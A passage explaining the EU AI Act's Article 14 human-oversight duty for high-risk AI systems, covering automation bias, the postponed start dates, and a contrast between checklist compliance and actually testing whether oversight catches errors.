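The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must supply these systems in a way that helps overseers stay aware that they may accept the output automatically or trust it too much. The article calls this tendency automation bias and particularly mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

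This duty doesn't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a July 2026 amendment moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and decisions about public benefits. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the start date is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Software that fills in ordinary invoices is unlikely to count as high-risk.

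The article requires awareness of automation bias but sets no limit on how many errors users may miss. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on the companies that supply AI doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also discusses how hard the awareness requirement will be to enforce.

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes checking compliance either with a checklist or by testing whether the oversight works. A form that displays a warning about automation bias might pass the checklist even if its users leave most of the unflagged errors uncorrected. Only testing would reveal those errors, and it would require an experiment much like the one with the clerks.
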